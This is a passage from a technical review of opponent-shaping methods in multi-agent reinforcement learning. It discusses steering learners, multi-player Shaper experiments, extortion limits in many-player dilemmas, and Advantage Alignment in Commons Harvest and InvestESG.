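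Once the optimizer can estimate the payoffs accurately enough, it can steer the learner again. At the Stackelberg solution the learner is typically indifferent between two actions, so a small error could lead it to choose the wrong one. The optimizer therefore accepts a slightly lower payoff and plays a mixture to which the desired reply is strictly best. If the learner's total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, and the estimate is accurate enough, the optimizer's total shortfall grows like $T^{3/4}$, so its average shortfall per round approaches zero.

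The optimizer can make the estimate with only partial knowledge of the learning rule. In games where each player has two actions, it only needs to know that the learner always shifts towards the better reply to the optimizer's last move. It can then find the learner's point of indifference by binary search. For larger games, Zhang and colleagues assume a particular family of gradient-type rules with known step sizes. The optimizer plays each of its actions in turn and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's policy changes.

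Their impossibility result does not rule out M-FOS, because it concerns an optimizer that has a single run against a learner that could be using any no-regret rule. M-FOS trains over many runs against co-players that always use the same rule. The two lines of work also differ in how much the steering player can gain. In matching pennies the Stackelberg value is 0, and a no-regret learner will not average much below 0, so nobody can exploit it for long. Yet Shaper beat a naive learner in nearly every round of the iterated version. The Q-learner of Fung and colleagues is just as vulnerable. When it alternates between heads and tails and loses every round, it would have won half the rounds by always playing the same side, so its regret grows with every round.

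*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) drops the no-regret assumption. It studies "Markovian" agents, whose next policies depend only on their current policies and the rewards. Many gradient learners are Markovian in this sense. A mediator outside the game gives the agents extra rewards to lead them to a desired outcome. In one example, two players can hunt together for 5 points each or gather separately for 2 each, and a player who hunts alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners often settle on gathering, but suitable extra rewards can move them to hunting.

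The mediator knows the game and has a finite list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one. It can simulate all of them, but it gets only one run with the real agents. Huang and colleagues choose a strategy with the best average score across the candidates, where the score combines a weighted reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for payments. They prove that no other strategy does at least as well on both outcome and payments under every candidate and better under at least one. If some strategy comes close enough to the goal under every candidate, and the weight on the goal is large enough, the chosen strategy also comes close under all of them.

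The mediator's strategy must depend on past play, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially, as it does in Case II of R-FOS. When the list of candidates is short, Huang and colleagues avoid this growth by tracking only the current policies and the probability of each candidate. A shaping agent with a similar list could do the same, but it would still have to influence its co-players through its own play and could not pay them to cooperate.

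*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator with even more tools. The mediator does not know the players' payoffs and observes only what happens in each round, but it can make payments, recommend actions and assign each player a "context". Players have no regret within each context and keep a separate learning state for each, so a new context gives the mediator a fresh learner. M-FOS gets something similar when its training run restarts.

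The mediator first learns the payoffs and then steers the players towards the equilibrium it prefers, where no player gains by disobeying the recommendations. After $T$ rounds, the remaining distance from this outcome is of order $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment is of order $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average payment therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. Halving its bound takes about 256 times as many rounds.

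In one-shot games, Yorulmaz and Başar need about $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to learn the payoff differences to within $\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of players and $M$ is the number of joint actions. For five players with two actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 400,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also cite a lower bound for any learning method, which grows at least like $nM/\log M$. With two actions per player, $M=2^n$, so the number of rounds needed to learn the whole game grows exponentially with the number of players. But this bound applies to a mediator that must learn everyone's payoffs. A shaping agent may need to know much less. In one-shot matching pennies, for example, it can win by predicting a single move.

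## Shaping in games of three to five players

Souly and colleagues tested how a neural-network shaping agent performs with several co-players, which the R-FOS bound cannot predict. Their version of Shaper works with any number of co-players and shaping agents.

### How several Shapers train together

With one Shaper, training works as in the two-player version, except that several co-players now update at the same time after each episode.

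When a game has several Shapers, the evolution strategy needs a rule for which of them to credit for a good trial. Souly and colleagues treat all the Shapers as one unit. At the start of a trial, they sample a population of groups, each with a full set of Shapers, and every group plays against copies of the same co-players. The parameters of the most successful groups then determine the next generation. Shapers from different groups never meet, so each one adapts only to the partners that evolved alongside it.

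The Shapers therefore train as a team. Selection keeps or discards them together, and the pseudocode records a single trial reward instead of one for each Shaper. A Shaper that gives up points to help its partners can survive as long as the group does well. Agents from different developers would have no such arrangement because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, centralised training is impossible when agents must be developed separately. The results for several Shapers are thus much stronger evidence about coordinated teams than about selfish agents that meet for the first time.

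### The four games

A trial consists of 1,000 100-round episodes. In every round, each player makes a single choice to cooperate or defect, and that choice affects everybody.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 2 points for each co-player who cooperates, and 1 more point if it defects itself. With two players, this is the game that Foerster and colleagues used, apart from a constant added to every payoff.
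- In Snowdrift, snow blocks a road that everyone uses. Those who shovel share a fixed cost, and all players benefit if at least one shovels. If nobody does, all get a low payoff. Souly and colleagues give no numbers for this game.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, each cooperator pays 3, and every player receives 5 if enough of them cooperate. The game requires two cooperators out of three players, three out of four, or three out of five.
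- In the Stag Hunt, each hunter pays 3. If enough players hunt, everyone receives 6 times the fraction of players who hunted, including those who stayed at home. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

The paper gives two thresholds for the Stag Hunt. The text requires more than half of the players to hunt, but the formula requires at least half. The thresholds differ only in the four-player game, where the text requires three hunters and the formula requires two.

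In the games other than the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is sometimes the best choice in a single round. In Snowdrift, a player should shovel only if nobody else will. In the Commons and the Stag Hunt, a player gains by cooperating only when its contribution completes the required number, and loses by cooperating if enough others do. This differs from the usual Stag Hunt, where a player wants to hunt if the others do.

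Souly and colleagues compared Shaper with naive learners and with LOLA over five random seeds, and normalised global welfare to make it comparable across games. The naive learners were recurrent networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The LOLA agents estimated their gradients from sampled play.

### One Shaper among naive learners

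In most of the games, a single Shaper led to higher global welfare than a LOLA agent did. It also scored more than its co-players in every three-player game, which Souly and colleagues call exploitation. The gaps were largest in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. With more co-players, its success varied, and it had particular trouble in the Commons and the Stag Hunt, which reward cooperation only when a majority cooperates.

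A Shaper can exploit its co-players and still raise global welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, each additional cooperator raises total welfare by the same amount. If a Shaper always defected while two naive learners always cooperated, welfare would still be two thirds of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation. With four naive learners, it would be four fifths of the way.

Snowdrift is a more extreme case because the shovellers share a fixed cost, so the total payoff is the same whether one player shovels or all of them do. Global welfare therefore measures only how often somebody shovels. A Shaper that gets one naive learner to clear the road in every round achieves the highest possible welfare, although that learner bears the whole cost.

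The paper is inconsistent about how far these gains extend. Souly and colleagues write in the introduction that shaping methods "consistently help achieve higher global welfare than baseline methods". But they report in the caption for the single-Shaper results that both Shaper and LOLA fail to improve on naive learning as the number of players increases. They also caution in the abstract that the relative performance of shaping falls with many co-players. The evidence therefore supports a gain in small groups that shrinks as the group grows.

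In the abstract, Souly and colleagues also credit "model-based" methods with the improvement over naive learning. LOLA is model-based because it uses an explicit model of the co-player's update, whereas Shaper is model-free. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that model-free methods do better in the larger games, so "model-based" in the abstract is probably a mistake for "model-free".

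### Several Shapers in one game

Souly and colleagues then replaced some of the naive learners with Shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers and fell when Shapers were the majority. A third is one Shaper in a group of three, and one or two in a group of four or five.

Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to Shapers exploiting the remaining naive learners too heavily. This is hard to reconcile with team training. They do not define what made a group successful, but suppose it was the highest total reward. A Shaper that cooperates loses 1 point, but each of its partners gains 2. With two or more Shapers, cooperating therefore raises the team's total in that round, whatever the naive learners do. Universal cooperation is best for both the team and global welfare. If two Shapers defect against a cooperating naive learner, each earns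 a point less than it would if all three cooperated. So either the search settled on a poor solution or the groups were competing on some other measure.

In Snowdrift, adding Shapers raised welfare. Souly and colleagues explain that only one player has to shovel, and that several Shapers can more easily coordinate on which naive learner will do it.

Shapers that had not trained together might do worse. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Shapers trained against naive learners play copies of themselves. One of the games was Chicken, which has the same structure as two-player Snowdrift. Each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. Shaper scored lowest in self-play of the seven methods tested in that game. Lee and colleagues suspect that training only against naive learners had mainly taught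 Shaper to exploit. In a two-player Stag Hunt, however, Shaper had the highest self-play score, so Shapers that have not trained together do not always do badly.

Adding Shapers did not raise welfare in the many-player Commons and Stag Hunt. The one success came with two Shapers and one naive learner, where one Shaper cooperated and the other defected. In the Commons, this gives the Shapers 2 and 5 points if the naive learner also cooperates, the highest total the pair can get. It makes no difference to a team which Shaper gets the 5, but two independent Shapers would each try to get it.

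With more players or more Shapers, the teams failed to coordinate, even though they had the advantage of evolving together. There is therefore little reason to expect independent Shapers to do better in these games. Souly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adding more capable agents is a promising way to improve games like the Commons. Their results give some support for adding one such agent to a small group, but not for adding many.

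### The games change with the number of players

Comparing three, four and five players does not isolate the effect of group size, because the incentives change too. For example, Souly and colleagues point out that if everyone in the Commons plays at random, enough players cooperate 31% of the time with four players but 50% of the time with five. They infer that randomly searching agents can discover the best outcome more easily in the five-player game.

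A naive learner, however, responds to its own payoff, not to the group's success. The second-to-last column of the table shows how much a player gains by cooperating when exactly one more cooperator is needed. The last column shows how much a player loses on average by cooperating instead of defecting when all the others choose at random. Both columns were calculated for this report from the published payoffs, using the formula's threshold for the Stag Hunt.

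| Game | Players | Cooperators needed | Random play succeeds | Gain when decisive | Average loss from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 3 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Commons | 4 | 3 | 31% | 2 | 1.13 |
| Commons | 5 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 1.13 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 2 | 69% | 0 | 1.13 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.28 |

In both games, the initial pressure to defect more than doubles between three and four players. This could account for much of Shaper's difficulty in the larger versions, even if the number of co-players had no effect of its own. The five-player Commons is no easier than the four-player one for a naive learner that starts near random play, but the group can tolerate two defectors instead of one, so a Shaper that defects does not need every naive learner to cooperate.

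The four-player Stag Hunt also has different thresholds in its formula and its prose description. Under the formula, a player who would complete the hunt has nothing to gain by joining, but under the threshold in the prose it would gain 1.5.

Group size also affects how to read the Stag Hunt's welfare scores. Each participant in a successful hunt adds 3 points to the total, so welfare is highest when everyone hunts. But once there are enough hunters to succeed, nobody else has a reason to join. A group that stops at the formula's threshold gets 67% of the best possible total with three players, 50% with four and 60% with five. Welfare scores can therefore drop from three players to four even if both groups coordinate equally well.

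The prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner comparison because cooperating always costs 1 point, although the potential benefit grows with group size. When everyone cooperates instead of defecting, each player gains 3 points in a group of three and 7 in a group of five. A single Shaper also controls a smaller share of each co-player's payoff in a larger group. Its choice is worth 2 points to each co-player at every group size, but in a group of five, each co-player can get up to 6 more points from the other three.

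Theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues in 2014 describes more exactly how this control weakens. It extends zero-determinant strategies, the family that includes Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, to games with many players. A player can still keep its own payoff equal to the group average at any group size. In this prisoner's dilemma, it can do this by cooperating with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the previous round.

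Extortion becomes harder in larger groups. Applying the theory to the payoffs of Souly and colleagues gives the largest ratio an extortioner can enforce between its own gain and its co-players' average gain, with both gains measured relative to universal defection. The ratio has no upper limit with two players, but it is at most 4 with three, 2 with four and 1.6 with five. These limits apply to a fixed strategy in an endlessly repeated game. Shaper can exploit how slowly naive learners adapt, as M-FOS did with two players, and so exceed the limits for a while. The limits are still a reason, independent of how Shaper trains, to expect weaker exploitation in larger groups.

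### Advantage Alignment with seven or more agents

Much of the later work on shaping still uses two players. Lee and colleagues compared nine methods in two-player games and left Harvest and Cleanup, two standard many-player dilemmas, to future work.

One method, Advantage Alignment, has gone further. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the assumption that co-players take an action more often when they expect a higher return from it. An agent can then influence its co-players by changing how much their actions are worth to them.

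The method works with advantages. An action's advantage is the difference between the return it brings and the average return of the policy in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent $i$'s advantage $A_t^i$ at time $t$ with

$$A_t^{*,i}=A_t^i+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^i\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A_t^j.$$

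The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting more. The last sum measures how good the current step is for everyone else, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term. The agent learns to favour actions that help the others when things have gone well for it, and actions that hurt them when things have gone badly. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat.

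With many players, the formula gives the same weight to every co-player's advantage, so an agent that has suffered from one defector becomes less helpful to everybody. The agent also needs estimates of the others' advantages during training, but it doesn't need to differentiate through a co-player's update, as LOLA does, or train over long trials, as Shaper does.

Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy harvesting destroys the supply. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a reference exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 each. The best of the other methods scored 0.94, and PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39. Under rules taken from an earlier contest,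 these scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they do not show how a typical run performs.

The agents' behaviour depended on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, most runs produced agents that harvested greedily. With $\beta=2$, agents moved between bushes and left enough apples for regrowth. They earned the highest collective return when playing among themselves but were open to exploitation. Agents with $\beta=1$ guarded particular bushes, zapped intruders, and scored best in evaluation. Players cannot target a defector this way in the games of Souly and colleagues, where the only way to punish one is to defect against everyone.

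Commons Harvest also tests something different from the Shaper experiments. During training, five copies of the current agent played with two of its earlier versions, and during evaluation no agent learned. The result shows that Advantage Alignment can produce cooperative agents that resist exploiters, but not that one agent can steer several independent learners. The method also lacks independent support. Lee and colleagues excluded it from their two-player tournament because it failed their reproduction test.

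*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. Five companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing that risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, even very strong incentives for green investment hardly changed the outcome. To create a social dilemma, the researchers made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original calibration.

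In this modified game, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with green incentives. It reached the same final climate risk of 0.48, the lowest the simulation permits, while spending less on mitigation. Its agents shared the cost and spent mainly when the risk was rising. In another test with up to ten agents, it kept wealth high, but learners trained on summed rewards failed to do so once there were more than two companies and two investors.

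The companies shared one set of parameters, and the investors shared another. PPO did better without this sharing, so Duque and colleagues compared the best version of each method. They also found a source of cooperation in Advantage Alignment that does not depend on steering other agents. Early in training, an agent's estimates of future return lag behind its improving policy, so its actual returns tend to exceed the estimates. This makes the sum in brackets positive on average, and the formula then rewards agents for helping one another, much as a shared reward would. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents from settling into mutual defection.
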